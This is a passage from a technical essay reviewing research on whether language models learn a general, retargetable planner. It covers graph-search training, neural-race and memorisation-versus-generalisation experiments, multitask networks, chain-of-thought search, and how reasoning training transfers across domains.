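Making the model larger did not seem to help. When Saparov and colleagues kept the model at eight layers and used larger graphs, the chance that training would succeed fell to almost zero. When they kept the graphs at 31 points and used larger models, they found no clear relationship between model size and the amount of training needed to find a good solution. Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but the model still struggled with larger graphs. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) also reports that training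 succeeds less often on larger graphs, but attributes part of the difficulty to features of the particular task.

Size helps more when the model can avoid searching. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025), models learned from examples whether one point in a fixed graph leads to another. Some graphs were grids whose connections ran only in set directions, such as right and up, so a model could answer by comparing coordinates. Larger models did increasingly well on these grids but did not improve comparably on graphs made of many separate chains, where no such simple comparison works. In Millidge's terms, the larger models were better at learning an amortised solution.

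### Later results on depth, training and size

Theoretical work suggests that the difficulty lies more in training than in what transformers can represent. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backtracks. They proved that two layers are enough to do this efficiently if the model writes down each point it visits. With $k \geq 3$ layers, a transformer can also look ahead by

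$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps before choosing a branch, which is 2 steps for 3 layers and 129 for 10. Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training on suitable data leads a two-layer model to a search method that works on unseen graphs, but their training result doesn't cover the deeper models.

The order of the training problems can matter too. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a model trained first on trees one level deep, and then on trees two levels deep, learns a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees.

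Huang, Nickell and colleagues, including Saparov, tested this approach in pretrained language models in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026). They replaced graphs with made-up facts and rules, such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and the model had to give the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. Training began with short lookaheads and moved to longer ones each time the model reached 98% accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. Without the gradual increase, it levelled off at about 45%.

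With this training, larger models did look further ahead. Huang and colleagues compared four Pythia models, which had seen the same pretraining data, and fitted a curve to the progress of the three that kept improving:

$$L = L_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-(C/C_0)^k}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the lookahead reached, $C$ is the computation used in training, $C_0$ and $k$ set the shape of the curve, and $L_{\max}$ is the ceiling that $L$ approaches.

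| Pythia model | Lookahead reached with equal computation | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 9 | not estimated |
| 410 million | 44 | 51 |
| 1.4 billion | 58 | 82 |
| 2.8 billion | 94 | 235 |

The largest model had reached only 133 by the end of its training, so its ceiling of 235 is an extrapolation. Factors other than size also affect the ceiling. Qwen3-0.6B had an estimated ceiling of 324 when it started from its pretrained weights, higher than any Pythia model's, but only 120 when it started from random weights. General pretraining evidently gives a model something it can use for search.

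These lookaheads overstate how much searching the models do. The hardest problems had only two branches, one leading to the goal and one to a dead end. When Huang and colleagues allowed more branches, the lookahead that Qwen3-0.6B reached with the same computation fell from 128 to 72 with three branches and 64 with four. The ceilings therefore reflect how long a chain a model can follow more than how many alternatives it can consider.

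Their most relevant evidence for a shared planner concerns transfer to other reasoning tests. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the artificial proofs, gradually increasing the lookahead to 48, then gave it 14 such tests. It beat a version trained without the gradual increase on 11 of them, and 8 of the gains were statistically significant. The largest gain was on a test of deduction from stated rules, where accuracy was 54.9%, compared with 40.6% for the other version.

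The model may have reused its machinery for following chains of implications, and that machinery would then be a shared subroutine like the addition neurons. Most of the significant gains were on tests of logical deduction, which the artificial proofs also require. On a test of reasoning about graphs, the model scored slightly lower than the other version, but the difference was not significant. Huang and colleagues did not trace any circuits, so we don't know whether the model uses the same parts of the network for the proofs and the other tests.

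## When training favours one shared solution over many narrow ones

The argument for general search assumes that training favours one compact procedure over a collection of narrow ones. Nobody has observed which of the two develops in a large language model as it learns to plan. In small networks, though, researchers can control the number of tasks and can often calculate what a narrow or a general solution would predict. Several of these networks switch from one kind of solution to the other, depending on the number of tasks, the size of the network and the length of training.

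### Why shared pathways learn faster

Training changes a weight only on examples where that weight affects the output. A part of the network that serves many tasks therefore gets more updates than a part that serves one. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) works out the consequences in networks simple enough to solve mathematically.

The set-up that Saxe and colleagues studied resembles translation. With 10 languages, there are 100 routes from an input language to an output language, counting each language paired with itself. A network could have a dedicated pathway for each route or pass everything through one shared representation of meaning. Their networks have $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output, and switches called gates open one route at a time. The relation between input and output is the same on every route.

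Let $P$ be the number of routes that use a given hidden pathway. If $B_1$ is the strength of the connections into and out of the pathway, and $B_2$ the strength of the connections inside it, then for each pattern in the data

$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\,B_2B_1E, \qquad \tau\frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2E, \qquad E = S - B_2B_1^2D.$$

Here $S$ measures how strongly the input predicts the output, $D$ measures how much the input varies, $\tau$ sets the unit of time, and $E$ is the remaining error. The factor $P/M^2$ is the share of training examples that use the pathway. With 10 kinds of input and 10 kinds of output, this share is 1 for a fully shared pathway and 1/100 for a dedicated one.

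Suppose that $S$, $D$ and $\tau$ are all 1 and every strength starts at 0.2. According to the equations, the shared pathway on its own takes about 17 units of time to produce half of the correct output, while the dedicated one on its own takes about 413. When both are in the same network, the dedicated pathway's strengths grow only from 0.20 to about 0.21 by the time the shared one reaches that point. Both learn from the same remaining error, so once the shared pathway has removed most of it, the dedicated one has almost nothing left to learn from. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race.

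Training doesn't always favour the shared pathway, because sharing brings little advantage when each kind of input appears with only a few kinds of output. In the simulations, shared solutions reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the routes, and the network could then also handle the routes left out of training. Saxe and colleagues found about the same threshold with altered versions of two standard image datasets, which had 1,600 and 10,000 routes.

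The initial weights also had to be small. Networks with large initial weights learned the trained routes just as well, but they relied mostly on their initial random connections and failed on new routes. Good performance on the training tasks therefore doesn't show whether a network has found a shared solution.

These results depend on a favourable set-up in which the researchers set the gates by hand. A language model has to learn for itself when a couplet and a sentence about accountants need the same machinery.

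### How many tasks a transformer needs

The next experiment has no gates, and the network has to find the general procedure itself. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to work out a hidden rule from examples in the prompt. Each task is a list of eight numbers, $w$. The prompt contains up to 16 examples of an input $x$ and an output

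$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise},$$

and the model has to predict the output for each new input. Before training, the researchers drew a fixed set of tasks at random, ranging from a handful to about a million, and the model saw only those tasks in training.

There are two good ways to do this. A model can memorise the training tasks and use the examples to work out which one it is facing. If $r_i$ is the total squared error that stored task $w^{(i)}$ makes on the examples so far, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, the best estimate of this kind is

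$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-r_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-r_i/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Stored tasks that fit the examples badly get almost no weight. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard formula that calculates $w$ from the examples without any stored list:

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ collect the inputs and outputs seen so far. The first method is the best possible on the training tasks, and the second is the best possible on new ones. Since both have exact formulas, Raventós and colleagues could compare the transformer's predictions with each.

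With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers located a threshold by training the model on more examples of the same tasks. Below the threshold, the extra examples made the model more like the memorising formula. Above it, they made the model more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. For an eight-layer transformer, the threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

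That number is small compared with the variety of possible tasks. When the researchers increased the length of $w$ from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold only about doubled each time, even though the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with that length.

Model size and weight decay also affected the threshold. A smaller, four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised that threshold. Widening the eight-layer model did not, so the effect of size seems to level off. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the model's predictions worse. This favours johnswentworth's side of the dispute about compact solutions, at least for regression, because the penalty pushed the model towards the general procedure.

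### Speed or lack of room

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found that the threshold in a simpler task does not arise because the network runs out of room to memorise.

One experiment used a set of randomly generated items, each with one of two labels. A prompt showed 100 items with their labels, then repeated one of the items without its label. The model could supply the missing label from memory, or it could find the same item earlier in the prompt and copy its label. Copying also works for items that were not in the training data.

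A transformer with a single attention layer switched from memory to lookup at about 10,000 items, although in separate experiments the MLP that did the memorising could memorise sets of up to 50,000 items given enough time.

To explain the switch, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model in which an MLP memorises, an attention head looks up labels, and the answer comes from the sum of their outputs. Let $w$ be how strongly the head's output affects the answer, and $\beta$ how sharply the head attends to the matching item. Early in training, with $N$ items in the prompt,

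$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

The term $c_1$ reflects the MLP's remaining error. It starts at about 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorises, while $c_2$ stays between 0 and 1. The MLP and the head don't interfere with each other directly, and the MLP slows the head's learning only by removing the errors that the head would have learned from.

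With few items, the MLP finishes memorising them before the head has learned to look anything up, and the head then stops learning. Memorisation time grows roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long. The time the head needs on its own doesn't depend on the number of items, so above some number the head finishes first.

The simplified model assumes that the two circuits are independent, but Nguyen and Reddy tested the resulting predictions in the original transformer. The theory predicted that the threshold would grow as the number of items in the prompt raised to the power of 1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41. It also predicted that runs near the threshold would either learn to look up labels fairly early or never learn to. About 250 runs with different random starting points split this way. Two models with the same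 design and data can therefore end up with different mechanisms by chance.

### How a network can lose its general solution

A general solution that forms first may not last. In the lookup task, the attention head removes most of the error, which greatly slows memorisation by the MLP but doesn't stop it. If training also penalises large weights in the head, continuing errors are needed to offset the penalty. As the MLP memorises the remaining items, those errors diminish, the head's weights shrink, and the model loses its ability to handle new items. Researchers call this transience. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced it only when they penalised the head more heavily than the MLP.

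In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that speed and room both matter, but at different points. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The model could either memorise the training chains and identify which one had generated the prompt, or estimate the probabilities from what had followed the current symbol earlier in the prompt, using a circuit much like the one that copies a repeated sequence.

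| Number of training chains | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorises the chains and never learns the general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns the general method, then gives it up for memorised chains |
| Above about 7,000 | It keeps the general method |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the model learns the general circuit relative to how quickly it memorises. When Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in the general circuit alone, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the model the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Neither change reduced the model's capacity for memorised chains.

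The upper threshold seems to depend on room. In a stripped-down version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the MLP that turns a recognised chain into predictions cut the upper threshold by a factor of ten. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because close to the threshold the general method lasts too long to see it disappear. The time before it gives way grows roughly as

$$(7000 - K)^{-2},$$

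where $K$ is the number of chains. Going from 1,000 chains to 4,000 would make the general method last about four times as long.

A different approach asks which solution is worth its complexity. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treated a transformer's behaviour as a blend of a memorising and a general solution. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

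$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

$\Delta L$ is how much better memorising fits the training tasks. The second term is how much more complex the memorising solution is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each solution's complexity by compressing its code and data. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the trained models.

Early in training, the second term dominates, which favours the simpler, general solution. The first term grows with training, so a better fit can eventually outweigh the extra complexity. In a made-up example where $\gamma$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\Delta L$ is 0.02 and the complexity term is 10, the two terms balance after 250,000 steps. If doubling the number of tasks halves the gain in fit and doubles the complexity term, they balance after 4 million steps, 16 times as many.

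With only three fitted constants, this formula predicted the outputs of transformers very closely on regression, on a labelling task and on guessing the mixture of balls in an urn. In regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. The formula describes only behaviour, so it can't show that the two solutions use separate parts of the network. Gibson and colleagues found some evidence of this by tracing their model, in which both methods begin with an attention layer that picks up the previous symbol and separate after that.

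In their urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues found that models trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. They therefore also dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that models above the diversity threshold move only towards the general solution. Some apparently permanent general solutions might disappear with enough training. In practice, it may be impossible to tell whether a solution that lasts the whole training run would last forever.

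### One network, many different tasks

In all these experiments, the tasks are variations on one problem. Planning for a rhyme and planning for a verb differ more than that, so networks that learn several distinct tasks at once are a useful comparison. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, on 15 tasks modelled on experiments with people and animals. In one task, the network receives a direction, stores it during a delay and then responds in that direction. In another, it has to respond in the opposite direction.

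The researchers analysed the networks' fixed points, which are states of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. To remember a direction, a network settles into one of many fixed points arranged in a ring, each standing for a different direction. The researchers then gradually changed the input that specifies the task. If the fixed points for one task moved smoothly into those for the other, without any appearing or vanishing, the researchers counted them as shared between the two tasks.

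Tasks that needed the same step usually shared the same fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues call these structures dynamical motifs. This is a stronger kind of sharing than a motif common to two planning circuits, because the tasks use the same parts of the network. Silencing the group of units behind one step mainly harmed the tasks that needed that step. Three tasks had at least one step unlike any in the other tasks, and the networks handled those steps with separate machinery.

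Driscoll and colleagues suggest that this sharing arises because the tasks have steps in common, and that the way networks learn may also contribute. Limited capacity doesn't seem to explain the sharing, which persisted in networks nearly ten times as large.

The shared steps made new tasks easier to learn. The researchers trained networks on two tasks: responding in the opposite direction without having to remember it, and responding in the same direction from memory. They then froze the existing weights and trained only one new input signal, for responding from memory in the opposite direction. These networks learned the new task about as quickly as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to reverse a direction were slower and less reliable.

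This is good evidence that training can produce reusable parts without anyone designing them. But these parts are single steps, such as storing a direction or reversing it, so in a planner they would correspond to shared subroutines. Reuse may also be easier for a recurrent network than for a standard transformer.

Pressure towards compactness can even separate tasks. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks to calculate five results from two numbers $a$ and $b$ ($a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$), while penalising the use of connections. They scored how specialised each layer's most important weights were for a single calculation. In the last hidden layer, the score rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The first layer remained much more widely shared between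 calculations.

So a network under pressure to use fewer connections can end up with shared early layers and a separate, compact circuit for each task in its later layers. This complicates the argument that compactness favours a single planner. However, part of the separation comes from the network's design, because it had separate output units for each calculation, which encouraged its last layers to specialise. A language model, by contrast, uses the same vocabulary for every task. Ordinary weight decay also produced much less specialisation in the deeper layers than a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

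### Where the comparison with planners breaks down

In the toy tasks, even the narrow alternative to a general solution is shared machinery rather than a set of separate circuits. The memorising transformer that Gibson and colleagues traced uses one circuit for all of its chains. It summarises the prompt in a vector that identifies the chain, and a later MLP converts this vector into predictions. When the researchers replaced the vector with one from another chain, the model made the predictions that suited the other chain. The circuit therefore takes its target as an input, as long as the target is on its stored list.

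A language model that handled each planning task separately might have some attention heads for couplets and others for articles. The experiments on memorisation can't show whether those heads would merge, because in them a general circuit competes with a memorising one, and whichever succeeds first holds the other back. Later in training, the memorising circuit sometimes replaces the general one, but never the reverse, so these experiments contain no case of a shared circuit replacing narrow ones.

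In the toy tasks, the experimenters also know that a single procedure works for every problem. Ridge regression solves all the regression problems, and copying a label works for every item. Nobody knows whether one procedure of manageable size could plan rhymes, verbs and computer programs, and if none exists, training cannot produce one, however varied the tasks are.

Tasks in ordinary text are also hard to count. Choosing "an" before "accountant" and before "octopus" could count as one task or two, and such decisions affect the total for a training set. Raventós and colleagues make a similar point about measuring diversity in language, so we can't use their threshold to estimate how many planning tasks a language model needs. Nguyen and Reddy add that larger models may contain many competing circuits, and that natural tasks have no clear line between memorising and generalising.

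### What to expect of planners

These experiments still suggest that more varied planning tasks should favour a shared planner, provided the tasks combine the same parts in different ways. A model can get its target word from a rhyme, a sum or a description, and preparing for that word can mean choosing an article, a verb or a whole phrase. These sources and kinds of preparation resemble the kinds of input and output in the neural race. If training covers many of the combinations, machinery that connects any source to any kind of preparation should learn faster than separate machinery for each pair. The shared machinery has no such advantage if rhymes only ever lead to phrases and sums to verbs.

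Varied training tasks alone don't guarantee a shared solution. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) analysed regression in a simplified transformer and found that adding training tasks could either lower or raise the error on new ones, depending on how well the new tasks matched the kinds of variation prominent in training. By analogy, training on thousands of extra couplets might fail to improve planning in code, or even make it worse.

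The effect of size is harder to predict. Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers with wider MLP blocks memorised more, and that the fitted penalty on complexity fell as the blocks got wider. In the regression experiments, too, the smaller model switched to the general solution with fewer tasks. Both results suggest that a larger model could have room for many narrow planners. But the neural race favours shared solutions because they are learned faster, whatever the network's capacity, and the recurrent networks still shared when they were much larger. Developers also tend to train larger models on more text, which may contain more kinds of planning. A comparison between a small and a large language model therefore mixes at least two influences, model size and training data, which could have opposite effects.

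The outcome may also depend on how long training lasts. If planners behaved like the circuits for Markov chains, a shared planner could appear partway through training and later be replaced by narrow ones, and the finished model might contain no trace of it. This seems less likely for language than for a short, fixed list of tasks, because ordinary text has many rare words and unusual situations. Nguyen and Reddy's theory implies that when rare items make up a large part of the data, the model never finishes memorising them, and the general solution always has errors to learn from.

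Rare tasks should also gain the most from sharing. In the neural race, a pathway learns faster when a larger share of the examples use it. Suppose that choosing between "a" and "an" made up half of all the examples that call for planning. A circuit dedicated to that choice would get half as many updates as a planner shared by every task, but its simpler task could make up the difference. A circuit for a task that made up 1% of the examples would get only a hundredth as many updates as the shared planner, so it would need a much greater advantage to keep up.

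Frequent tasks may therefore keep their own circuits. If a model learns to choose between "a" and "an" early in training, as Hanna and Ameisen's account of piecemeal planning would suggest, it makes few errors on that choice by the time a more general planner starts to form. The errors that shape the general planner would then come mainly from other tasks, so training would do little to make it take over this one. Shi and colleagues report that changing the weight given to each task changes how a network divides up its connections, which is consistent with this explanation, but no one seems to have tested it on planning circuits. If it is right, a large model could have a general planner for unusual problems and still choose "an" with a separate circuit, and researchers who compared only the most common planning tasks would miss the general planner.

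## Planning in written reasoning, and whether it transfers between domains

The planning circuits that researchers have traced mostly operate while a model writes its answer. But current models usually reason in writing before answering a hard question, and they do much of their planning in this text, called a chain of thought. Planning in writing lets a model work towards almost any goal that can be put into words, even if no circuit inside it could plan for all of them. It may also leave fewer errors that training could reduce by developing a general internal planner.

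### How a chain of thought can work as a search

In the number game Countdown, the player combines a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, the target is 32, and the player must use every number. A model might first write that 30 + 4 − 3 = 31, then abandon this attempt because it misses the target and leaves 25 unused. It might then write that 32 = 8 × 4, so it needs to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. Since 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, the answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, which the model can check.

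*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes four behaviours that make this kind of text a search, and the example has all of them. The model verifies results, backtracks from a failed attempt, sets a subgoal (making 8), and finds that subgoal by working backward from the target. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) explains the parallel between conventional search and Tree of Thoughts, a method that keeps several lines of reasoning open and uses a search strategy to choose which one to extend. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model has to keep track of these lines and choose among them in its own text.

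In written reasoning, the goal is part of the prompt, so the same procedure can be used for a different goal or a different kind of problem. Written reasoning therefore broadly fits the description of retargetable search. It also isn't limited by the network's fixed depth, since the model can keep writing.

The range of goals can be wide in practice. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new planning tasks in eight domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each prompt formally described the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal, and a separate program checked the plans. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best of three conventional planners solved 234. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205.

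Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, though it wrote much more reasoning. In four of the domains, it often recognised the underlying puzzle anyway. It solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so recognition doesn't explain its success.

Its methods were less general than its range of goals. In the blocks puzzle, it often moved everything onto the table and rebuilt from there, which is a well-known trick. Its written reasoning mixed tricks like this with general problem-solving.

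Some text that looks like search may also involve little searching. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models on maths, science and general knowledge questions. The models proposed an answer about eight times per question on average, but in about 87% of cases it was the same answer every time. Once they had an answer, they were mostly rechecking it, though the count leaves out anything they tried and rejected before then.

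### Whether written planning replaces internal planning

If a model can write its steps down, each forward pass only has to produce a reasonable next step or detect that the last one failed, rather than find the whole route. As in the neural race, written search could then remove most of the errors that a general planner inside the network would learn from, although nobody seems to have tested this.

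Reinforcement learning may push the other way. In ordinary next-word training, the model predicts each word of an existing text, $x_t$, from the words before it, and training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

This encourages some preparation, because the error on a later word also trains the earlier activity used to predict it. But the earlier words always come from the text, so a model that would have written "there are" before "1 dog" never has to continue from its own mistake.

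In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole attempt and gets a reward at the end. Training follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A\,\nabla \log p(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is a token that the model wrote, $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and $A$ is how much better the attempt did than others at the same problem. If one attempt in four succeeds, $A$ is 0.75 for every token in that attempt and −0.25 for every token in the others, leaving out a rescaling. A bad early choice therefore becomes less likely even if the attempt only fails much later.

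This kind of training therefore penalises bad planning, but the reward is the same whether the planning happens in text or in hidden activity. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown, they saw some of the checking move from the text into hidden activity. At first, the model wrote out checks, such as noting that a product was too high. Later, it tried one solution after another without comment and stopped at the right one, so it must have been checking them internally. Checking a sum is a small step, though, and the model still wrote out its search.

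Models can also learn to revise an answer without words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons over many steps in its hidden activity. On 32% of questions, it settled on one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another. In 72% of these switches, the answer it dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the switches weren't random. Because this model repeats its computation many times before it answers, it is weak evidence about what a model would learn to do in a single forward pass.

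Reinforcement learning also needs some successful attempts to reward. After the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already verified and backtracked fairly often, while Llama rarely did. When Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples of these behaviours, it caught up, even if all the solutions in the examples were wrong. When the examples were instead padded to the same length with filler, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%.

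When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining, the two most like backward planning. This may be because Countdown rewards guessing and checking more, so other tasks could have the opposite effect.

### Training in one domain and testing in others

If reasoning training improved a general planner, we would expect it to help on tasks the training never covered. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that many had improved at maths without improving much elsewhere. The type of training predicted transfer better than model size did.

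To test this, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward for the right answer.

| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
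| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods improved maths about equally, but only reinforcement learning also helped with programming and preserved the ability to follow instructions.

The large gain in planning is less impressive than it looks. Huan and colleagues also trained a version of the model to imitate short solutions without extended reasoning, and it had the highest planning score of all, 69.3. Its average maths score rose only from 27.7 to 32.3, so better reasoning can't be the main cause of its high planning score. The original model may have been able to solve more planning problems than its score suggests but failed to give its answers in the expected form.

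This one test also distorts their summary measure, which divides the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in maths:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

The short-solution version scores +741.5, compared with +79.6 for reinforcement learning, because its planning score rose more than sixfold while its maths score barely improved. The individual test scores are a better guide than these figures.

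Transfer also depends on which domain is being tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a training set called Guru that covers six domains: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program does, and questions about tables. For each domain, they trained separate copies of Qwen2.5, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples. The models improved at maths, code and science whichever domain they were trained on, but improved substantially at each of the other three only when trained on that domain.

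The pattern was much the same at both sizes. A comparison with existing models supports the same conclusion for logic-grid puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on maths scored 1.0 and 0.6 out of 100, and their 32-billion-parameter counterparts scored 0.5 and 1.2. Models trained on all of Guru, which includes such puzzles, scored 39.4 and 45.2. Scores near zero are odd on a test that gives partial credit, so the maths models may have had trouble with the answer format as well as the logic.

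Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that maths, code and science benefit from any reasoning training because the base model has already seen so much of them. That would explain why Huan and colleagues found broader transfer, since several of their tests were in science and code. On this account, training in one domain mostly brings out abilities the model already has in another, and doesn't have to give it a procedure that works for both.

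Training in one domain can even lower performance in another. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a model trained on science and then on maths scored 12.9 points lower in science than one trained on science alone. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on one visual task can instil a default strategy that is wrong for others. For example, training a model to cross a frozen lake made it slightly worse at the number game 2048. The two tasks must depend on some of the same weights for this to happen, but a planner that properly adapted to each new goal would not carry over the old strategy.

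Transfer seems to work best when a new problem rearranges familiar steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers than before and solutions with an unfamiliar structure. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), even when a model could solve each subproblem, reinforcement learning extended its ability to chain them together only if earlier training had included some chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found only small gains on tasks that needed a skill missing from training.

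The starkest failure to transfer is between planning domains. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 40,000 problems and plans from ten domains, written in the same formal language that Corrêa and colleagues used. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but for none of 500 problems from two other domains. Further training that rewarded the model's own valid plans didn't help with the new domains, so learning from whether its plans worked was not enough to produce a general planner here.

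This model learned to output a plan directly, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro could reason at length first. That may explain part of the contrast, but Gemini is also far more capable and was trained differently.

### New machinery, or better use of old machinery

Reasoning training might build new circuits or teach a model when to use the circuits it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's text into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind, they found a direction that steered the base model towards that kind of step.

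They then had the base model solve maths problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the researchers steered the base model towards the kind of step that the reasoning model's activity indicated. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

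With one 32-billion-parameter pair, for example, accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 61.1% to 81.8%, which closed about 60% of the gap to the reasoning model's 95.8%.

Recovery averaged 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four trained by imitation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation installs new ones. The steering was applied to only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning. In two of these models, picking the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

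However, the hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, which supplies the timing throughout. The researchers also trained the steering directions to reproduce that model's choices. The average recovery combines different results for small and large models. On the two harder maths tests, recovery was 83% to 107% in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but only 49% to 60% in those with 7 and 32 billion. Reinforcement learning may therefore have added something to the larger models that a few existing directions can't reproduce.

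Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning reuses representations the base model already has. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction in a base model's activations that triggers backtracking in the reasoning model fine-tuned from it. The direction doesn't directly promote words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract than those words.

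Models may also often reuse existing machinery after learning by imitation. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located neurons that help a small maths model reason, then amplified the same neurons in a related model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions. The second model's accuracy on a set of maths word problems rose from 75.2% to 78.0%, so some of the old machinery evidently still worked. However, Venhoff and colleagues could recover almost none of the gain from imitation in a similar pair of models.

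If Venhoff and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning could produce a kind of general planning without merging any planning circuits. The circuits for individual steps would stay the same, and the model would get better at choosing between them. The part that chooses could be shared across domains, but Venhoff and colleagues tested only maths.

### Features that work in several domains

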